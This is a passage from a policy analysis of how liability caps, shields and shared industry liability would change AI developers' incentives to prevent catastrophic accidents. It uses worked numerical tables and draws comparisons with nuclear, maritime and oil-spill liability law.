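| $200 billion cap | Large group | None | None | $50 billion | $1,800 billion |
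| | Listed company (*A* = $1 trillion) | None | None | $50 billion | $800 billion |
| | Listed company (*A* = $200 billion) | None | None | None | None |
| | Small developer | None | None | None | None |
| $1 billion shield | Large group | $2.5 billion | $25 billion | $250 billion | $2,000 billion |
| | Listed company (*A* = $1 trillion) | $2.5 billion | $25 billion | $250 billion | $1,000 billion |
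| | Listed company (*A* = $200 billion) | $2.5 billion | $25 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| | Small developer | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

### What the three limits do

The $16 billion cap makes no difference in a $5 billion accident, because no developer would owe more than $2.5 billion. In a $500 billion accident, it saves the large group 94% of what it would otherwise pay. It saves the listed company 94% if share value counts and 92% if only liquid assets do, so the cap greatly weakens deterrence on either measure.

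The effect of the $200 billion cap depends on how much the listed company's owners can lose. If they can lose only its liquid assets, the cap has no effect. If they can lose $1 trillion, it saves them $50 billion in a $500 billion accident and $800 billion in a $5 trillion one. The higher figure is usually the better measure of deterrence, because the owners would lose the value of their shares. The cap would therefore probably weaken the company's incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

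Of the three limits, only the shield affects the small developer. It reduces the owners' loss in each of these accidents from their whole $2 billion company to nothing. A cap of $2 billion or more would not affect them.

The shield also discourages the small developer from containing an accident. If the developer kept a $5 billion accident down to $1 billion, it would owe $500 million instead of nothing.

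No developer has enough reason to prevent a $5 trillion accident, even without a limit. The large group would pay 40% of the harm, the listed company 20% or 4%, and the small developer 0.04%. Reducing the harm from $5 trillion to $4 trillion would save none of them anything. The $16 billion cap makes this problem much worse for the richer developers, because they would save nothing by reducing the harm unless it fell below $32 billion.

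The small developer has the same problem with any harm above $4 billion. Start-ups that sell AI services built for one profession may have it at much lower levels of harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof problem, because young companies with little money often provide them. Their contracts also frequently limit customers' claims.

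### Weighting the harms by how likely they are

Suppose each developer has a 1% chance each year of causing the $5 billion harm, and a harm ten times as large is one-tenth as likely (a tail index of 1). Each of the four sizes of harm then adds $50 million to the expected annual harm, for a total of $200 million. The table shows each developer's expected annual payments.

| Developer | No limit | $200 billion cap | $16 billion cap | $1 billion shield |
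|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | $95 million | $72 million | $43 million | Nothing |
| Listed company (*A* = $1 trillion) | $85 million | $72 million | $43 million | Nothing |
| Listed company (*A* = $200 billion) | $72 million | $72 million | $43 million | Nothing |
| Small developer | $22 million | $22 million | $22 million | Nothing |

A safeguard that halved the chance of every accident would be worth $100 million a year to society. If it cost $30 million, the large group and the listed company would both buy it under unlimited liability. They would also buy it under the $200 billion cap, because it would save each of them $36 million. Under the $16 billion cap, it would save each only about $21 million, so neither would buy it. The small developer would save at most $11 million, so it would not buy the safeguard with or without a cap.

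If the safeguard cost $40 million, the $200 billion cap would also stop the large group from buying it, and would stop the listed company if its share value counts.

If courts required the $30 million safeguard under a negligence rule, the two richer developers would still buy it with the $16 billion cap, because complying would save them the full $43 million. The shield would remove the incentive to buy it under either rule.

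These decisions also depend on who makes them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to continue to largely run the company through a special class of shares, so their attitude to risk may matter more than the total loss to shareholders.

The shield removes all expected payments only because every harm in the example is above $1 billion. Suppose each developer also had a 10% annual chance of causing $500 million of harm. That would add $25 million to its expected payments, with or without the shield. The shield would then remove 79% of the large group's expected payments and 47% of the small developer's.

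The caps' effects depend much more on the tail index. The table shows the share of expected payments that each cap removes.

| Developer | Cap | Index 1.5 | Index 1 | Index 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | $16 billion | 16% | 55% | 81% |
| Large group | $200 billion | 3% | 24% | 49% |
| Listed company (*A* = $1 trillion) | $16 billion | 15% | 50% | 75% |
| Listed company (*A* = $1 trillion) | $200 billion | 2% | 15% | 33% |
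| Listed company (*A* = $200 billion) | $16 billion | 14% | 41% | 62% |
| Listed company (*A* = $200 billion) | $200 billion | None | None | None |

With an index of 1.5, someone could reasonably call the $200 billion cap harmless for most safeguards, even for the large group, but the cap removes about half of that group's expected payments if the index is 0.7.

### Changing the payable share

This table shows how much the caps save the owners in the $500 billion accident, depending on what share of the harm the developer owes. The lowest share is close to the share Union Carbide paid for the deaths at Bhopal, if each life is valued at $10 million.

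| Developer | Cap | 2% payable | 10% payable | 50% payable | 100% payable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group, or listed company (*A* = $1 trillion) | $16 billion | None | $34 billion | $234 billion | $484 billion |
| Large group, or listed company (*A* = $1 trillion) | $200 billion | None | None | $50 billion | $300 billion |
| Listed company (*A* = $200 billion) | $16 billion | None | $34 billion | $184 billion | $184 billion |
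| Listed company (*A* = $200 billion) | $200 billion | None | None | None | None |
| Small developer | Either | None | None | None | None |

The conclusion about the $16 billion cap holds for this accident unless the payable share of the harm is 3.2% or less, at which point the cap stops mattering. The conclusion about the $200 billion cap is more fragile. At a 10% payable share, the harm would have to exceed $2 trillion before that cap saved anyone money.

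The shield applies whatever the payable share is, because its threshold depends on the harm, not on what the developer owes. But the lower the share, the less the shield can remove.

The cap's effect also depends on whether the developer always owes half the harm or has a 50% chance of owing all of it. In the second case, the $200 billion cap would save the large group an average of $150 billion in the $500 billion accident, three times as much as in the first. The cap would still save the listed company nothing if only liquid assets counted.

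### Changing the ability to pay

The next table returns to a 50% payable share and varies how much the owners can lose in the $500 billion accident. It includes $60 billion because that was roughly Anthropic's valuation when Trout assessed AI developers in 2025.

| Ability to pay | Possible example | Loss with no limit | $16 billion cap saves | $200 billion cap saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | A subsidiary of the large group | $10 billion | None | None |
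| $60 billion | Anthropic in early 2025 | $60 billion | $44 billion | None |
| $200 billion | The listed company's liquid assets | $200 billion | $184 billion | None |
| $300 billion | The listed company after an industry collapse | $250 billion | $234 billion | $50 billion |
| $1 trillion | The listed company's value after the accident | $250 billion | $234 billion | $50 billion |
| $2 trillion | The large group | $250 billion | $234 billion | $50 billion |

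Once a developer can pay the full $250 billion it owes, extra wealth makes no difference. Its exact valuation therefore matters only for accidents that might bankrupt it. For the $5 trillion accident, it would matter a great deal whether the company was worth $300 billion or $1 trillion.

The small developer could also grow several times larger without reaching the $16 billion cap. Trout put the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion in 2025 and Scale AI, a US start-up, at about $13 billion. The cap would have made no difference to a company of either size.

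### Comparing a cap with revenue

Judging a cap as high or low by its size relative to a company's sales is a mistake. Alphabet and Anthropic could both pay far more than $16 billion, so if each owed $25 billion, half of a $50 billion harm, a $16 billion cap would save each of them $9 billion. The saving is the same even though the cap is about an eighth of Alphabet's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which was $127.6 billion (Li, *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion*, 2026), and almost all of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter.

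Multiplying revenue by a standard figure doesn't solve the problem. Trout estimated in 2025 that investors valued Anthropic at about 30 times its last annual revenue, OpenAI at about 75 times and xAI at about 800 times.

### Treating a shield as a cap

Someone who sees "$1 billion" in a bill might mistakenly enter it as *K*. The error can be spotted if the results show a developer still paying $1 billion after an accident that the shield covers. It is easy to miss for the large group in a $500 billion accident, because it overstates the payment by only $1 billion out of $250 billion. For the small developer, it makes it look as if the owners still have $1 billion to lose when they have nothing.

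The mistake also hides the shield's effect just above the threshold. If an accident causes $1.5 billion of harm and the developer is liable for half, it owes $750 million. A $1 billion cap would not reduce that amount, but the shield would eliminate it.

According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a qualifying developer "shall not be held liable" for critical harms, and the summary lists no amount that the developer would still owe. The act would also stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, so a federal law could have ended the shield without a vote in Illinois. Several policy experts told WIRED that the bill was more extreme than those OpenAI had supported before, according to a report reprinted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026).

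### Using an old valuation

Trout concluded in 2025 that a $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt Anthropic. That was reasonable for a company worth $60 billion, but Anthropic was worth about 29 times as much at the end of its first day of trading. Using the old valuation would imply that a $200 billion cap could never matter to Anthropic, and that the $16 billion cap would save it $44 billion in a $500 billion accident, instead of $184 billion or $234 billion.

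A change in share price doesn't always require a new assessment. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offering price, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), and $2.01 trillion when trading opened, according to ABC News. If two-thirds of even the lower value survived an accident, the company could still pay $250 billion, so the rise wouldn't change the result for a $500 billion harm. A valuation that is undated or predates a company's latest sale of shares deserves more suspicion.

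### Ignoring the group's structure

This error occurs when an assessment uses a parent's market value without establishing which company would owe the damages. If the large group's only liable company were a subsidiary with $10 billion, the $16 billion cap would save the owners nothing, rather than $234 billion, in a $500 billion accident.

A developer's corporate structure can change quickly. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, it kept xAI as a subsidiary so that xAI's debts and legal liabilities stayed separate from its own (The Star, *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, 2026). Three months later, Elon Musk announced that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" (Xinhua, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). Counting all of SpaceX's value in March could have made an assessment far too high, and counting only xAI's assets now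 could make it far too low. Musk's announcement alone doesn't establish which company owns the models or employs the researchers, so an assessor would have to check both.

A rich shareholder can lead to a similar mistake. Trout considered xAI less judgment-proof than other start-ups partly because Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backed it. But shareholders normally don't owe a company's debts, so Musk's fortune would be available to victims only if he chose to put more of it into the company. Trout's other reason was xAI's supercomputer, whose 200,000 chips were worth roughly $4 billion. Trout did not know whether xAI owned or rented the chips, and victims could not claim rented ones.

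### Confusing what victims receive with what owners lose

The operator that causes a US nuclear accident pays only a small part of the $16 billion available to victims, and it can spread its payments to the shared layer over several years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), operators pay no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor towards that layer. At that rate, the maximum shared payment of about $158 million per reactor would take seven years. If the operator earned 8% a year on its money and made the first payment after a year, the cost would be about $120 million in today's terms. No accident has yet exceeded the first layer of insurance, so operators have never had to make these payments.

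An AI law could create the same gap. If five developers split a $16 billion limit equally, *K* for the developer that caused the accident would be $3.2 billion. In a $50 billion accident, the limit would save the large group $21.8 billion instead of $9 billion, although victims would still receive $16 billion.

Compulsory insurance can widen the gap further. If the small developer had to carry $16 billion of cover under a $16 billion cap, victims of the same accident would receive $16 billion instead of at most $2 billion. The insurer would pay all of it, and the owners would pay only the premiums.

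## Choosing between a fixed cap and one that grows with the firm

A $16 billion cap sets the same dollar limit for every developer. A legislature could instead adopt a scaled cap, which sets the limit as a proportion of the developer's size, such as 10% of its ability to pay, *A*. The table compares the $16 billion cap with this 10% cap for the developers from the worked assessments.

| Ability to pay | Most the owners can lose with a $16 billion cap | Most the owners can lose with a 10% cap |
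|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion (no reduction) | $200 million (90% less) |
| $200 billion | $16 billion (92% less) | $20 billion (90% less) |
| $1 trillion | $16 billion (98% less) | $100 billion (90% less) |
| $2 trillion | $16 billion (99% less) | $200 billion (90% less) |

The fixed cap has no effect on the small developer because it is far more than that developer could pay. The 10% cap reduces what the developer's owners could lose, already a small amount, by nine-tenths. For a developer that can pay more than $160 billion, the 10% cap is higher than the fixed cap, so it preserves more deterrence.

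The next table shows expected yearly payments under the same assumptions as before. Liability is strict, and half of each harm is payable. A $5 billion harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, and each tenfold increase in size makes a harm one-tenth as likely.

| Ability to pay | No cap | $16 billion cap | 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $22 million | $22 million | $2 million |
| $200 billion | $72 million | $43 million | $47 million |
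| $1 trillion | $85 million | $43 million | $61 million |
| $2 trillion | $95 million | $43 million | $72 million |

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of every accident. The small developer would buy it with no cap or with the fixed cap, because the safeguard would save it $11 million. Under the 10% cap, the safeguard would save only about $1 million, so the developer would not buy it. If the safeguard cost $30 million, the two richest developers would buy it under the 10% cap but not under the fixed one.

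A legislature can avoid both weaknesses by setting the limit at $16 billion or 10% of ability to pay, *whichever is greater*. The small developer then keeps its whole incentive, and the richer ones face the higher percentage limit. A cap at whichever amount is *smaller* would have both weaknesses, so the choice between "greater" and "smaller" can matter more than the choice of percentage.

### What happens to a fixed cap as a developer grows

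Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion in early 2025. The offering price at its November 2026 listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). With those values for *A*, a $16 billion cap would have left the owners with up to 27% of the company at stake in 2025 but only about 1% at the listing. A $200 billion cap would have made no difference in 2025. At the listing, it would have removed up to 87% of what a judgment could take.

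The $16 billion cap would have had to rise to $400 billion in less than two years to keep the same 27% at stake. Adjusting it for inflation would have added at most about $1 billion.

A scaled cap would have kept up with the developer's growth, but it would also fall if the developer's value fell. That is reasonable when the developer has become poorer for ordinary reasons. But if the accident caused the fall, the cap would be lowest after the worst accidents. The law should therefore measure the developer's value as of a date before the accident.

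### Limits based on the size of a ship

US shipping law (govinfo) generally limits a shipowner's liability to "the value of the vessel and pending freight", which is the money the ship was earning on the voyage. Courts use the ship's value after the accident, so a sunken ship can leave almost nothing for victims.

*50th Anniversary of the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims* (Martinez Gutierrez, 2026) puts the claims from the sinking of the *Titanic* at about $22 million. The American limit was less than $100,000, the value of the recovered lifeboats plus the money paid for passage and cargo. The owner and manager of the *Dali*, the container ship that destroyed a Baltimore bridge in 2024, asked a court to limit their liability to about $44 million. Officials expected a new bridge to cost well over $1 billion.

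Congress added a minimum to the liability cap for deaths and injuries on most seagoing ships. The U.S. Code's *Limit of liability for personal injury or death* sets this minimum at $420 per ton, or $4.2 million for a 10,000-ton ship. The amount has not changed since 1984, and inflation has removed about two-thirds of its value.

Most other shipping nations use tonnage alone, which an accident doesn't change. IMO's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)*, from the United Nations shipping agency, gives the limits in force since June 2015. They are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit based on several major currencies that has usually been worth $1.30 to $1.50 in recent years. Applying the rates to four sizes of ship gives these limits:

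| Ship's tonnage | Deaths and injuries | Property and other claims | Combined limit per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0 million SDR | 1.5 million SDR | 2,265 SDR |
| 10,000 | 12.7 million SDR | 6.3 million SDR | 1,903 SDR |
| 100,000 | 91.2 million SDR | 45.6 million SDR | 1,368 SDR |
| 200,000 | 151.6 million SDR | 75.8 million SDR | 1,137 SDR |

A ship's liability limit rises with its size, but more slowly. Martinez Gutierrez defends this sliding scale because it makes the owners of larger ships pay more without burdening them excessively. An AI cap could work similarly, with each additional dollar of a developer's value raising the cap by less. Such a cap would fall between a fixed cap and a flat percentage, and would remove a larger share of deterrence from the richest developers than from those in the middle.

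Tonnage also doesn't measure the shipowner's wealth. A company with one old tanker faces the same limit for a spill as a company with 500 ships, if the ships that spill are of the same tonnage. That limit could be far more than the first company can pay and trivial for the second.

Even a scaled limit needs updating if its rate is set in money. In 2009 the cargo ship *Pacific Adventurer* spilled oil off Australia, and the liability limit fell well short of the cost of the response. Australia asked for higher limits, and governments adopted a 51% increase in 2012 that took effect in 2015. The change took six years from the spill, even though a 1996 agreement had created a faster procedure for raising the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Anthropic's value rose 25-fold in a third of that time.

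Shipowners rarely lose their liability cap. To remove it under the 1976 convention, a claimant must prove that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly while knowing that it would probably happen. Some courts removed the cap more readily than the industry wanted, and in 2021 IMO members adopted an interpretation under which gross negligence is not enough and the crew's conduct doesn't count. If an AI law copied this test, a developer could keep its cap even if its engineers had been reckless, as long as its leaders had not.

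Different limits in different countries also give shipowners a reason to seek the lowest one. In December 2019, damage to an undersea cable from Sicily blacked out Malta, and evidence pointed to a tanker from Singapore. Malta applied the newer, higher limits and Singapore the older ones. Martinez Gutierrez explains that the law doesn't fully settle whether an owner can choose the country with the lower limit, or whether the other country must accept that choice. AI developers would have a similar incentive if several states or countries adopted their own caps.

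### Limits that follow prices, reactors or revenue

US oil spill law bases liability caps on tonnage for ships and sets them as dollar amounts for other facilities, and officials periodically raise both in line with consumer prices. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* describes these increases as necessary to preserve the law's deterrent effect. The adjustment that took effect in March 2023 set the cap for a large double-hulled tanker at the greater of $2,500 per ton or about $21.5 million, and the cap for an onshore facility, such as a refinery, at about $726 million.

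The $75 million cap on damages from offshore wells was not adjusted for inflation, and it had lost about 40% of its value by the time BP's well blew out. The government has since raised it to about $168 million. Adjusting for inflation preserves a cap's real value but doesn't make the cap grow with the companies.

The nuclear liability cap rises by about $166 million for each reactor an operator owns, so it grows with the amount of hazardous activity. An AI developer has no obvious equivalent of a reactor. The number of models it runs wouldn't reliably track the hazard, because one developer might run a single model for a billion people and another might run 20 models for a few thousand.

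The European Union ties the caps on some fines to a firm's revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is greater. This cap applies only to the fine, so victims can still sue for damages above it.

The percentage cap affects developers very unequally. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $12 billion for Alphabet, or about 0.3% of its market value, and about $138 million for Anthropic, or about 0.008% of its market value. Anthropic's maximum will be many times higher once its 2026 revenue counts, even if the danger from its models and the wealth of its owners stay the same.

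### What to measure

The ideal measure for deterrence would be *A* itself, but no company reports it, so a statute would have to use something that officials can observe.

| Yardstick | What it tracks | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Current sales | Misses valuable developers that sell little, and depends on which sales count |
| Net assets | Past investment and profits, minus debts | Misses most future profits, and falls if the company borrows to pay its owners |
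| Market value | What the owners could lose | Changes quickly, and is hard to establish for private companies |
| Computing power | The scale of training or use | Says little about wealth, and becomes outdated as training improves |

Revenue is easy to audit, but a cap based on it could be close to zero for a developer that has not sold anything yet. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a research start-up, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. Companies also have some choice in how they record sales. A developer that sells through a cloud provider might count everything the customers pay or only its own share. If the cap counts only AI revenue, a company like Alphabet would have to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI.

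A cap based on net assets can fall while the shareholders' stake is becoming more valuable, as it would have when Anthropic took a $72 billion charge in early 2026, mainly on its convertible notes.

Market value comes closest to what the owners can lose, and they have little reason to push it down. But market value can change a lot within a day. Using the values ABC News reported, a cap set at 10% of Anthropic's market value would have been about $150 billion at the offering price and $201 billion a few hours later. By the end of the day it would have been $175 billion.

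Even the closing figure is uncertain. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, used almost the same share price as ABC News but reported a value $450 billion lower. Bhuiyan must have counted roughly 13 billion shares and ABC News roughly 18 billion. Companies often promise shares to employees or lenders before issuing them, and a statute would need to specify whether those count. It could also limit the effect of daily price swings by using the average price over several months before the accident.

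Computing power is closer to tonnage, because it measures the activity instead of the owner. It might be a good guide to how dangerous a model is, but it could set the cap far above what a small developer can pay and far below what a rich one can. As a measure, it also goes out of date quickly. Friedman warned that rules based on a model's size could soon miss dangerous systems, because new designs can achieve the same capabilities with smaller models. A developer could also train several smaller models that work together. Shipping lawyers still argue about the similar question of how to calculate tonnage when several vessels take part in one operation.

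Whichever measure a legislature chooses, it should apply to the whole corporate group, for the reasons given earlier about splitting up companies. EU data protection law offers a model. In a 2025 case about ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, the Court of Justice held that the maximum fine depends on the revenue of the whole economic group. An AI statute would also have to make the parent company pay. Otherwise the group's size could raise a subsidiary's cap above what the subsidiary could ever pay.

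### The case for a fixed cap

One argument for a fixed cap is that everyone knows the amount in advance. A developer can plan for a maximum loss of $16 billion, and a court doesn't need to hear competing experts on what the developer was worth. Martinez Gutierrez credits predictability for much of the success of the shipping limits. However, those limits vary with a ship's tonnage, so a cap can be predictable without being the same for everyone. A percentage of last year's audited revenue would be nearly as certain as a dollar amount, and more certain than a percentage of market value.

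The second argument is that insurers need to know the most they might have to pay. Trout noted in 2024 that insurers charge extra when a risk is uncertain, and a cap removes some of that uncertainty. It also lets a legislature require enough insurance to cover the whole liability.

An insurer that sells $5 billion of cover pays at most $5 billion, whether the developer's liability stops there or continues to $1 trillion. A legislature can therefore cap the insurance that developers must buy without capping what they owe. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan required TEPCO to have 120 billion yen of cover for each nuclear plant but left the company's liability unlimited.

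The insurance argument also supports only fairly low caps. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. A $200 billion cap would be nearly a fifth of the $1.1 trillion that backs all US property and casualty insurance, so insurers could not cover it in full. Caps low enough for insurers to cover would remove the most deterrence from rich developers.

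Insurance matters more for compensation, because it can pay a small developer's victims far more than the developer could. That is a good argument for compulsory insurance, but the developer doesn't need a liability cap to buy it.

### Making other developers pay the rest

All of these caps limit what victims can collect from one company. Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, would instead let victims collect up to what the whole industry can pay. If a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest.

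In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman compares the scheme to state insurance guaranty associations, which make other insurers pay the policyholders of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. A formula might combine the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

Suppose a start-up that can lose only $2 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident for which it would owe $50 billion. Three richer developers would split the remaining $48 billion equally. A safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve the chance of the accident.

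| Who benefits | Yearly saving without the scheme | Yearly saving with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each of the three other developers | Nothing | $8 million |
| All four together | $1 million | $25 million |

The start-up still has too little reason to buy the safeguard, but its rivals now have a reason to make sure it does. They could pay for the safeguard, refuse to do business with the start-up until it complied, or report it to a regulator. The scheme's main attraction is that it creates an incentive to prevent accidents at companies too poor for liability to influence directly, which no cap on those companies can do.

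But none of the three would spend $10 million alone to save $8 million. They would have to share the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay. Friedman expects developers to reach agreements on safety standards, outside audits and shared tools for making AI systems behave as intended. Developers now have little reason to create such tools for others, because rivals can easily copy them. Under the scheme, giving a tool away would reduce the developer's own expected payments. Friedman thinks competition law would probably allow such agreements but suggests an explicit exemption to make sure. The exemption would need clear limits, since rivals who meet to discuss safety could also agree to keep prices high or new companies out.

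### When the other developers start paying

The scheme's effect on the company that caused the accident depends on when the other companies begin to pay. In Friedman's simplest option, they pay only after the responsible company has paid everything it can. Its owners then lose as much as they would under unlimited liability, so the scheme doesn't weaken their incentives.

Friedman also considers having the other companies start paying earlier, either above a fixed dollar amount or above a percentage of what the responsible company can pay. For the responsible company, these thresholds have the same effect as a fixed cap and a scaled cap, respectively. If the others paid everything above $16 billion, a developer with $1 trillion at stake would lose only $16 billion, even though victims might receive the full amount.

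The reason for starting earlier is that a developer's collapse could do further damage. The developer might have been close to an important advance in safety, or a less careful company might buy its models. But as described earlier, a company can keep operating in bankruptcy while its shareholders lose everything. The law can therefore protect the research team without protecting the owners, which weakens this concern.

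If the others start paying earlier, Friedman suggests treating their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay. Full repayment with interest would restore most of the deterrence. Friedman also suggests denying the company government grants and legal protections, but it is much harder to predict how much that would cost the owners.

### Objections to shared liability

The formula for dividing the bill may not reward care. Friedman argues that developers would try to become less risky to lower their shares. But a developer's share would stay the same if it doubled its spending on safeguards without changing its computing power, model size or revenue. The formula would mostly encourage developers to be smaller. To reward safety, it would have to include something like the results of independent tests.

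The insurance associations that inspired the proposal are a discouraging precedent. Economists Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith reported in 1997 that insurers owned by shareholders made riskier investments after states created guaranty funds. Insurers stood to pay for one another's failures, but they did not monitor one another enough to prevent this. Part of the explanation may not apply to AI. A guaranty fund gives customers less reason to choose a safe insurer, whereas strangers harmed by an AI model never chose its developer. Many states also let insurers recover some of their payments through lower taxes, and an AI law could leave out that tax relief.

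Shared liability could also make developers less willing to publicize flaws in each other's models. Today a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model might gain customers by publicizing it. If it had to help pay for lawsuits over the flaw, it might prefer to warn the competitor privately and keep victims from finding out. A duty to report serious flaws to a regulator would reduce this risk.

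A disaster may reduce the industry's ability to pay just when victims need compensation. If governments responded by restricting all advanced AI, every contributor would lose value at once. Compensating the victims could then bankrupt careful developers as well as the one responsible, and investors would consider that risk before funding any developer. A limit on each contributor's share would protect developers but leave some victims unpaid.

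Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts holding developers liable. A low cap would undermine it in the same way. If the start-up in the example owed at most $16 billion, the other developers would have to cover only $14 billion instead of $48 billion. The safeguard would then save each of them about $2.3 million a year instead of $8 million, so even together they would no longer have enough reason to pay for it.
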